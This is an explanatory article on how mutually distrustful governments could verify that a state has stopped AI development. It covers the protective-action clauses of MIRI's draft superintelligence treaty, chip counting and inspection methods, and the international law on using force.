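# Verifying that AI development has stopped, as the condition for ending protective action

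## What it means to verify that AI development has stopped

Verifying that AI development has stopped means gathering enough evidence to convince mutually distrustful governments that a state or company no longer builds more capable AI systems. The need for this comes from proposals to halt work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The fullest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose staff expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let states take protective action, from cyber sabotage to air strikes, against a project that breaks the halt. One way to end that action is certification of cessation,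 a formal finding by an international body that the prohibited activity has stopped. No such body exists. The idea comes from draft treaties, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt theirs is missing.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by the draft's lead author, uses "verification" for any method that could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to agreed rules. A certificate has to be a yes or a no, even though this confidence comes in degrees.

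### What AI development consists of

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until its outputs improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model using less computing and a lot of human labour. People can copy the resulting weights like any other file, and anyone with a copy and the chips to run it can use the model.

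Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its weights. A treaty that bans large training runs but permits the use of existing models depends on telling training from inference, which is hard for an outsider. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, so an operator's assurance that a data centre does "only inference" needs checking. The big developers do both at scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of computing equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it used roughly half its computing that year for inference and half for research and development.

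AI development draws on chips, algorithms, data and skilled people. Chips are the easiest to count, and only they and the buildings that house them leave much of a physical trace. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a single chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two years, a training run would achieve what now takes one nine times as large, so a halt that limited only chips would gradually become less effective. Data means the text, images and code that a model learns from, some of it now generated by other models. Scher estimates that the people relevant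 to frontier work number in the thousands or tens of thousands, but expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. H100-equivalents measure the speed of any mixture of chips as the number of H100s that would do arithmetic at the same rate. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at the number format the draft uses. A cluster of 10,000 H100s working at half its rated speed would take a little over two days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the size above which the draft would ban a training run. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow outside monitored sites, would take about four years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5×10^26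 FLOP to train, which would take the 10,000-chip cluster more than three years.

The H100-equivalent is a rough measure because memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for inference. According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Four meanings of "it has stopped"

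Suppose a state runs a banned training project on 10,000 H100s in one data centre, and a rival cuts off the building's power by sabotage. The first state's government then announces that the project has stopped.

Verifying that AI development has stopped may mean verifying that the known project is inactive. Evidence for this is easy to get. The project's chips used to draw about 10 megawatts, so a meter reading near zero would support the claim, as would an infrared satellite image showing a cold roof or an inspector seeing that the racks are off.

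Verifying that AI development has stopped may mean establishing that there is no hidden project elsewhere in the country, which the meter cannot show. The agency would want sales records to learn whether the state bought 10,000 chips or 14,000, along with informants and searches of other buildings. Scher similarly says that verification can rely on agreed monitoring and inspections when the potential violator is known, but that the main difficulty is detecting that a project exists when the violator is unknown.

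A more demanding reading is that the state could not restart quickly. If the chips were intact, a repair crew might undo the sabotage in days, and a surviving copy of the weights would let the state skip the training it had already done. The agency would need an inventory of everything that remains, including the people, and an agreed meaning of "quickly". Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world decommissioned its existing AI chips and their supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Their draft leaves the chips in place under monitoring, even though this would give much less warning time.

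Finally, the government may mean that it does not intend to restart. The evidence on this is mostly documents and testimony, such as budgets, orders to staff, and what engineers say in interviews without a superior present. It is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a government can honestly give up a project and change its mind a month later.

Each claim can be true while another is false. A state may shut down the known site because it has moved the work elsewhere. It may still want to develop AI after losing all its chips, or lose interest while it still has them. These differences matter because the draft agreement uses several of these meanings. An imminent intention can justify protective action, a finding that the activities "have ceased" ends it, and a state that withdraws from the treaty must help to show that it will be "unable" to build the banned systems.

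### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors have for decades drawn a related distinction between correctness and completeness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether the declaration is correct (what the state declared is true) and complete (the state declared everything). Similarly, if a state declared three AI data centres, inspectors could confirm how many chips each held and what the chips were doing, but however carefully they checked, they would learn little about whether a fourth existed.

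The IAEA's results illustrate how much harder it is to verify completeness. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. Most of these states were not under suspicion, but the evaluation takes a long time even when a state cooperates.

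*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that earlier nuclear inspections, which were designed around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was exposed or ended before it produced a weapon. The IAEA has since said that its assurance that a state's declarations are complete depends on its ability to detect undeclared material and activities. When a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to detect undeclared activity if there was any.

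For AI, that chance depends heavily on the facility's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which parts of a verification system would fail first if dangerous AI came to need less and less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of known facilities to hold up, since inspectors who cannot tell what the chips are doing can have them switched off and check that they stay off. They expect the search for hidden facilities to become intractable, because a small facility looks like an ordinary building and there are a great many ordinary buildings. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out disputes over sovereignty, so it probably overstates the prospects for known sites too. AI chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation.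 An unplugged chip in a crate emits nothing that would help inspectors find it.

### False clearance and false refusal

An agency that must answer yes or no can err in two ways. It can certify that the activity has stopped when it has not (false clearance), or withhold the certificate when it has (false refusal).

A false clearance ends protective action while the project continues, now shielded by an official finding that it has stopped. Anyone who shares the drafters' belief that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could end human life will fear this error far more than a false refusal, which keeps a government under attack or embargo after it has done what others demanded. Its population suffers, and other governments learn that complying won't bring them relief. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is smaller or more distant may well consider a false refusal the greater harm.

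The agency needs better evidence to make both errors rarer. With a fixed body of evidence, it can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose, in the example of the 10,000 chips, that the agency will not certify until it has accounted for every chip. It will seldom clear a state that is cheating, but it will never clear an honest state that lost some chips and their paperwork in a fire. If it instead tolerates a shortfall of five per cent, the honest state could pass, but so could a state that secretly removed 500 chips. At half their rated speed, those 500 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven weeks.

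### Why an end to force is harder to certify

In routine nuclear monitoring, as Baker describes it, the state reports its material and sites, and inspectors return regularly to take measurements, check building layouts and maintain surveillance. Over the years, seals, cameras and visits provide an unbroken record of where controlled items have been, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. The long timescale helps inspectors because they can return the next year to anything that puzzled them.

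The agency that certifies an end to protective action starts with a gap in that record or, if the project was secret, with no record at all. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq in the 1990s and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 as precedents for such action. Force also destroys evidence. Nobody can read the serial number on a pulverised chip, and the logs showing what the chips had computed may well have been in the same building. A government that removed 500 chips the week before a strike can claim that they burned with the rest, which is also what an honest government would say if its chips had burned. An acting state that bombs a data centre when it could have cut the power and seized the hardware therefore makes later verification harder. The agency also has to work quickly, because the strikes or the blockade may continue until it reaches a decision.

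Inspectors also depend on cooperation from the state they inspect, and attacking that state makes it less cooperative. The IAEA has contrasted South Africa, whose authorities cooperated through a long and difficult process that eventually succeeded, with North Korea, whose early cooperation "eroded quickly" once problems surfaced. A state that foreign aircraft have just attacked has another reason to withhold information, because any list of its remaining sites could be used to choose targets. The draft agreement does little to ease that fear, since its technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, the two states most likely to have the means to strike.

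Those two governments would also each hold a veto over the technical body's decisions, so if either had carried out the attack, it could block the certificate that would oblige it to stop. A target state that foresees this has little to gain from giving the agency access, and without access the agency would lack the evidence it needs to clear the state.

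## The rule for ending protective action in the draft superintelligence agreement

Article XII of the draft agreement governs when a state may use force against an AI project and when it must stop using it. Scher and colleagues wrote the text as an example for negotiators and describe its numbers as best guesses. Their paper first appeared in November 2025 and was published again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference.

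### The limits and institutions behind Article XII

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, which is further training of an existing model, has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Some models that anyone can download today were trained with more compute than the main limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train.

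The draft agreement limits unmonitored sites to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any group of chips above that limit is a "covered chip cluster". Chips count as a group if they share a site or a fast data link. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would reach the post-training ceiling in about five months, so a state could break the agreement on hardware that nobody monitors.

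The member states form "the coalition", which has two organs. The Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency in this draft, tracks chips, supervises monitored sites and collects information, under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall. It has no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues thought one would be unprecedented, and unnecessary since every state would already have a strong reason to watch for superintelligence projects.

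Any member may request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but both Council members have to agree to it. The host state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and no member has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes that limit. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but their draft lets either Council member block an inspection, while under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it.

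### How protective action starts

A member may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is conducting, or "imminently intends" to conduct, activities aimed at developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target does not have to be a member. The acting state judges the evidence itself, because Article XII does not require advance approval from the Council or the agency.

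Under Article II, members must assume that AI development is "aimed at" superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation, so they do not have to prove what the developer wanted. This presumption makes protective action easier to start but harder to end. Even if nobody was trying to build superintelligence any more, the agency could not certify a halt until it had ruled out every training run above the limits, including post-training runs small enough for 16 chips.

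States are meant to use force only as a last resort, after trying sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could apply so often that the rule has little effect, since a large cluster can pass the training limit within days. The permitted measures are cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes on AI hardware and the physical disabling of facilities. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state may not use them as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. Other members promise not to retaliate against action that meets these requirements.

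The acting state must also publish a statement that identifies its targets, names the conditions for ending the action and commits to stopping once the target meets them. It can delay the statement until "security permits". The delay might be a few hours after an air strike, but it could be much longer for covert sabotage. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, is one of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, and neither has officially acknowledged doing so. Without a statement, a government that doesn't know it is under attack can't know what it must do to end the action.

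### The three events that end it

Paragraph 7 requires the acting state to stop protective action "without delay" after any one of three events. The first is the coalition's certification that "the relevant activities have ceased". The second is the "verified surrender or destruction" of covered chip clusters or other assets that could enable superintelligence, possibly combined with safeguards against restricted research. In the third, the acting state itself determines that the threat has abated and informs the agency.

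The clause on surrender or destruction is the loosest of these. It does not specify who verifies, or how many of the chips must be surrendered or destroyed. Suppose the target state has 10,000 H100s in a known data centre and another 2,000 in a secret warehouse. Missiles destroy the data centre, and satellite images confirm it. On a literal reading, this is a verified destruction of a covered chip cluster, so the acting state must stop while the other 2,000 chips are still running. Reading the clause to mean every cluster in the country would fix this, but someone would then have to establish that there are no others, which is the completeness problem again. The clause also omits model weights, which would survive on any backup drive outside the building.

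The acting state's own finding allows fighting to stop without a certificate, which is useful if the agency is slow or the Council is deadlocked. But the target state cannot rely on it, because no provision obliges the acting state to reconsider, and if two states were acting separately, a finding by one would not clearly bind the other.

### Whether the activity or the threat has to end

Paragraph 5 contains another rule, under which action will cease once the coalition has verified that "the threat no longer exists". This test is much harder to meet than the one in paragraph 7. If the state whose 10,000 chips lost power through sabotage then closed the project, the activity would have ceased, but the threat would arguably remain because the chips, the engineers and a copy of the weights would be intact.

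Strictly, the two paragraphs are compatible. Each names a condition sufficient to end the action, and neither contains the word "only", so meeting the easier condition should be enough. MIRI appears to read the article this way in its later summary of the agreement, which describes members as obliged "to terminate action once the targeted activities cease". But a government that wanted to keep bombing could point to paragraph 5 and argue that its work was unfinished. It could also set a harder condition in its own public statement, such as the surrender of every AI chip in the country, because no provision requires the statement's conditions to match those in paragraph 7.

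Negotiators could settle this by adding a sentence that gives paragraph 7 priority, if they decide they want that result. Testing whether AI development has stopped is easier, but it ignores how quickly the state could restart. Testing whether the threat has ended takes this into account, but the agency would then have to make a political judgement about how much remaining capability is tolerable.

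Article XII permits action against a state that only intends to start, and neither test works well in that case because there is no activity to cease. The coalition would have to certify that the state's intention had changed, and evidence of intention is the weakest kind. A certificate also does not protect the target for long, since any member could attack again if credible evidence of a new violation appeared a week later.

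### What the article leaves open

Article II defines twenty terms, in enough detail to give the data rate at which separate machines count as one cluster, but it does not define "credible evidence" or "certification." The draft therefore does not establish how strong the evidence must be to start protective action or to end it. The agency would not know whether to certify a halt when it thought one more likely than not, or only when it had almost no doubt. Someone who shares the drafters' fears could defend requiring little evidence to start action and much more to end it, while someone worried about abuse would want the reverse.

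The draft sets no deadline for certification either. "Without delay" binds the acting state only after the agency issues the certificate. The omission is odd because the rest of the draft is strict about time. Under the dispute procedure in Article XI, a state facing an accusation has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the ten days allowed under the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI.

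The target has no right under Article XII to request certification. A member under attack could complain under Article XI, which covers the misuse of protective action. The Council could then ask the agency to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. This might produce the evidence for a certificate, though the Council wouldn't have to issue one. A non-member can't use this procedure.

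The most serious gap is inspectors' access to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect efforts to stop the spread of AI hardware to concentrate on these states, and they are likely targets of protective action. Article X obliges "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors, but a treaty cannot ordinarily bind a state that has not accepted it. The agency would need an invitation, which the state taking protective action could demand as a condition for stopping. Alternatively, the Security Council could impose inspections, as it did on Iraq in 1991.

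### Who certifies, and what happens when the United States or China has acted

An earlier version of the article made a new international agency responsible for certification. This version appeared in September 2025 as Article XII of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its conditions for ending protective action are almost word for word the same as those in the later version. The agency is named "AIAI" in paragraph 5 and "ISIA" in paragraph 7, presumably because of an editing slip. The earlier version also required the Executive Council to report its review of each protective action to a conference of all the members.

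By November, the draft agreement assigned most verification to the leading members and their intelligence services instead of a central authority. "The coalition" replaced the agency as certifier, and the duty to report to a conference was dropped. This is more practical in one respect, because the American and Chinese intelligence services already exist and a new agency might need years to build anything comparable. But the state doing the bombing may be a member of the coalition, in which case it could help certify whether the condition for ending its own bombing has been met.

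The draft does not specify which organ issues the certificate, but the United States or China could veto it in either case. If the United States struck a data centre in a third country, it could block both the certificate and a finding that the strike was disproportionate, because the Council's reviews of protective actions also require consensus. The target's only remaining options under paragraph 7 would be to surrender its chips or persuade the United States to change its position.

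A strike on China itself would be stranger still, because either side could block the treaty's process for ending the conflict. China could not obtain a certificate if the United States objected, but it could veto any challenge inspection on its own territory and so withhold the evidence a certificate would require. As a member, China would also have promised not to retaliate against a properly conducted action.

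The draft could soften the veto by borrowing from existing treaties. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, and the draft could exclude the acting state from the vote on certification. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's default and let the agency's finding stand unless the whole Council rejected it. Scher and colleagues would probably answer that neither great power would sign such a text. They designed the Council to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and accept that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it considers necessary for its security. Even so, an agency finding that the acting state could not suppress would make it politically harder for that state to continue its protective action.

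### The stricter test for a state that withdraws

Article XV lets a member leave after twelve months' notice. During that year, the member must help the agency and the Council certify that it "will be unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". It must hand over or permanently disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, Article XII still applies to it.

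A state that withdraws openly and peacefully thus faces a harder test than one that cheated and was bombed for it, which can obtain a certificate just by stopping. This makes some sense when the cheating state is a member, because it returns to a system of monitored data centres, where a restart might be noticed, while a withdrawing state leaves that system. That reasoning doesn't apply to a target that never joined, since nobody was monitoring it before the strike or has a right to do so afterwards. For such a state, the test in Article XV seems more suitable.

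Literal inability is impossible to certify, because the state would keep its engineers and their knowledge, and could own up to 16 H100s without breaching the limit on unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also mention stronger options they left out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, locks that stop a chip from working unless several governments renew its licence, and placing important data centres in third countries. Any of these would also help to end protective action. For example, a state taking such action would have less reason to keep bombing chips it could turn off from abroad.

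### Why the drafters made the rule explicit

Arms control agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues wrote it down because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, and that a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. The threat is meant for governments that wrongly see superintelligence as a prize and so wouldn't be deterred by its dangers alone. Writing it down also let them attach restraints, including the duty to end protective action. MIRI adds that states that understand the danger may well attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, so the agreement tries to avert war by giving them inspections, dispute procedures and an orderly way to leave.

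The argument from deterrence applies equally to ending protective action. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that threatening to shoot someone if they take another step works only if they also believe they will be safe standing still. A government that expected the strikes to continue whatever it did would have little reason to close its project and some reason to speed it up.

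### How international law ends the use of force

Sabotaging or bombing another country's data centre is normally unlawful. The *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* list the circumstances that can excuse an otherwise wrongful act, including consent, self-defence and countermeasures. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote the articles.

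Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. *Article 51* recognises this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. A training run is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen, and others reject even that. The draft goes further than either view, because Article XII applies the test of imminence to activities aimed at *developing* superintelligence, which may be years away from harming anyone.

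Customary law adds that self-defence must be necessary and proportionate, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The draft borrows both words. The necessity requirement also limits how long force may last, because force that no longer serves to repel a danger is no longer lawful. This test is closer to paragraph 5 of the draft than to paragraph 7, since it depends on the danger and not just on the activity. It requires no certificate, so the defending state makes the first judgement itself, and other governments or a court may later decide that it was wrong.

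Lawyers disagree about whether a state keeps its right of self-defence once the Security Council has taken measures. *The Right to Self-Defense Once the Security Council Takes Action*, an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, concludes that it does, unless the Council states explicitly that the right has ended. On this view, an acting state could continue its strikes after the Council had imposed sanctions on the target. The Council is unlikely to decide when the strikes must end, because the United States and China each hold a veto there too.

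The rule for ending countermeasures looks more like paragraph 7. An injured state takes countermeasures to make a wrongdoer comply, using steps that would ordinarily break an international obligation, such as suspending a trade treaty. Article 49 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in Lexmea's edition, permits them only for that purpose and requires them to be reversible as far as possible. Under Article 53, they must end "as soon as the responsible State has complied with its obligations". Those obligations include stopping, making reparation and sometimes offering assurances that the wrong will not happen again, so countermeasures can lawfully outlast the activity that provoked them. The exception, in Article 52, is that the injured state must suspend them if the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court that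 can bind both sides, but the draft agreement provides no such court.

The law of countermeasures would cover only the milder measures in Article XII. It does not authorise force, which the commission's commentary leaves to other rules. A state might suspend a chip supply agreement as a countermeasure, but it could not bomb a data centre. A state can also take countermeasures only in response to a broken obligation, and a state that never joined the agreement has no obligations under it.

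The remaining legal basis is consent. When members agree that proper protective action is not aggression, they in effect consent in advance to being its target. It is doubtful whether a government can validly waive its protection against being bombed, and non-members have not consented at all. The legal case for Article XII is therefore weakest against non-members, the states about which the agency would have the least information.

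### How other proposals end enforcement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty with the same 10^24 limit, contains no clause on force. It would have each state monitor AI development on its own territory and test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run. States would report suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes by peaceful means. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the cap if it found compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built safely. Because this rule covers only the end of the ban, the Security Council would have to write the terms for stopping into its own resolution if it authorised force against a violator.

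*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. It argues that rival powers will sabotage any project that threatens to give one state dominance or to escape human control, and that fear of sabotage will hold everyone back. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

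Hendrycks and colleagues describe the steps of escalation in detail but give no rule for de-escalation. An attack would presumably end when the attacker was satisfied, which amounts to the third event in paragraph 7 without any duty to announce it. They see a role for verification before an attack, because the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A state with nothing to hide has a reason to accept inspections, since they may prevent mistaken attacks on its ordinary data centres. They suggest that AI systems could carry out the inspections, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility was building destabilising models.

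They do not intend the standoff to last for decades. In their account, economic growth and better relations would eventually allow the powers to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the benefits. Until then the threat of sabotage remains, so an outside body has nothing to certify. This avoids the difficulty in Article XII, but a state that abandons its project gets no formal release.

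### Objections to striking first

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay knew of no treaty that permits force against a non-member that has attacked nobody. The commenter wrote that Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osirak reactor in Iraq was no precedent because it was unlawful, and the Security Council had condemned it unanimously. But the commenter also thought that Israel had made the right decision, and defenders of Article XII can similarly argue that breaching the UN Charter is the lesser evil if the alternative is human extinction. Scher and colleagues also point to Chapter VII of the Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorise military measures. That would answer the legal objection, but only if none of the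 five permanent members used its veto.

Another complaint is that threats to sabotage superintelligence projects are "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* attributes this complaint to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It replies that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and that a rival who threatens sabotage is defending a balance of power. This is persuasive for a project that openly seeks such dominance, but much less persuasive for the draft agreement's trigger, which would let a member treat a training run half the size of DeepSeek-R1's as a bid for superintelligence.

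The most damaging objection is that states may lack the evidence they need to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that deterrence by sabotage depends on seeing what rivals are doing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption behind a ban enforced by air strikes, that outsiders can monitor some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time. If that assumption fails, states will strike projects that don't exist and miss ones that do. They would also struggle to know when to end protective action, because a government whose intelligence is too poor to show that a project exists would be no better able to tell that it had stopped.

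Those who favour a threat of force answer that the alternatives are worse. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that militaries want the capabilities a voluntary halt would forbid, so each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. They think a treaty without verification would be ineffective, and that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. If they are right, better verification would limit the use of force more than any wording in Article XII, because worried governments would have to guess less often about secret work.

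### Where governments stood in late 2026

The two governments that would form the Executive Council have started to talk about AI, in much more general terms than these drafts. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the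 talks included that agreement.

Britain wants a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of all the measures in these announcements, the independent checks come closest to verification, but Britain has yet to negotiate what they would involve.

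## Showing that known data centres have stopped

To certify that a known data centre has stopped, the agency has to find out which chips are there and either keep them switched off or check that they are used only for permitted work. In the earlier example, a rival's sabotage cut the power to a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The government has now declared the site and let an inspection team in.

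### Counting the chips

The inspectors need to know what to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement must specify which types of chip it tracks. Their analysis covers specialised AI chips, and they leave open whether someone could also use consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

H100s usually come eight to a server, so the team has about 1,250 servers to open. Inspectors could start at once because visiting a data centre, counting its chips and installing cameras requires access but no new technology, as Scher and Thiergart argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They then keep the count current by recording every chip that enters or leaves.

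It takes longer to show that each server's contents match its label. A state that wanted to keep 500 chips could replace them with broken or older ones. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, but labels are easy to copy. They could also time a chip on a known calculation, which a broken chip would fail and an older one would take longer to finish. Researchers are looking for marks that identify individual chips and are harder to fake, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) is part of this work.

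The inspectors don't have to test all 10,000 chips. If a share *p* of the chips are fakes and the inspectors test *n* at random, they have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of finding at least one. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, uses this formula for many kinds of random checks. With 500 fakes among the 10,000, testing 59 chips would find at least one with 95% probability. With only 16 fakes, the inspectors would have to test nearly 1,900. The agency therefore has to decide how many missing chips would matter before it can decide how many to test.

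### Chips damaged in a strike

The agency has to account for all 10,000 of the site's chips. Some will still be in place, and the state may have surrendered others or moved them to another monitored site. Inspectors can read the serial numbers of all these chips, test them and seal them in crates. If the state destroys chips under supervision, inspectors can record each serial number before the chip goes into the shredder, but a strike leaves no such record.

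Suppose aircraft have struck the building, and the inspectors find 6,000 working chips, 2,500 broken ones with legible serial numbers, and debris where the other 1,500 should be. If the state removed those 1,500 before the strike, it could use them to perform 10^24 FLOP in about 16 days.

There seems to be no tested method for identifying wrecked AI chips, so inspectors would have to combine partial evidence. Circuit boards and server frames also carry serial numbers, and some of these may survive a fire that destroys the chip's own label. The processor in an H100 is about eight square centimetres of silicon, so a forensic team could sift the debris and estimate how many processors the fragments came from. That estimate would not identify which chips were destroyed, and the state could have inflated it by scattering defective chips in the ruins.

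Records from before the strike would be more useful. If a camera had an unbroken view of the loading bay, or if a meter showed the building drawing its usual 10 megawatts until the explosion, the state would have had little opportunity to remove 1,500 chips. The meter is weaker evidence against small removals, because 9,500 chips running at a slightly higher load use as much power as 10,000. The agency would have to treat any chips still unaccounted for as possible hidden computing and look for them elsewhere.

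### Keeping the chips switched off

The simplest way to show that the remaining chips have stopped is to leave them without power. Engineers disconnect the building from the grid and from its backup generators and batteries. Inspectors then seal the switches and the server racks, install cameras and a meter, and come back to check them. The state does not have to reveal its code, its model weights or its customers' data.

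A seal shows that somebody has reconnected a cable, but it does not prevent them from doing so. With the power back on, the 10,000 chips could complete a banned training run in a little over two days, so monthly visits would come too late. The agency would need guards on site, or cameras and meters that raise an alarm immediately. It could also slow a restart by removing the cables that link the servers and storing them in another country.

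The cameras also have to guard against theft. Five hundred H100s fit in 63 servers, which together weigh about eight tonnes, and one lorry could carry them. If the cameras failed for a night, the inspectors would have to count the chips again. Cankaya regards seals and cameras as useful but doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable state. Cankaya therefore assumes continuous physical monitoring, with vetted guards if necessary.

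At the prices in the draft agreement, a shutdown would leave about $300 million worth of chips idle in the target state, along with any hospitals or businesses that relied on them. The drafters still treat it as a serious option. In their notes to the earlier treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website, they expect that chip owners could bypass today's remote monitoring, and conclude that inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously or the chips would have to remain off until monitoring technology matures.

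### Letting the chips run for permitted work

The same notes describe continued, supervised use of AI chips as an incentive to join the treaty. A state that could keep its existing AI services would also have more reason to admit inspectors after a strike. The agency would then have to find out what the chips were doing, even though their operator might be trying to deceive it.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which they call layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate equipment, one tapping network cables and the other measuring physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers only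 projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully built, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures.

They are more cautious about the present. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but how much depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal they are. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems. Several groups worked on those problems in 2026, and their results vary widely by method.

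### Power measurements

When many chips train a large model, they use more power while calculating and less while exchanging results. This cycle repeats with each training step, about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because users' requests arrive at irregular times and vary in length.

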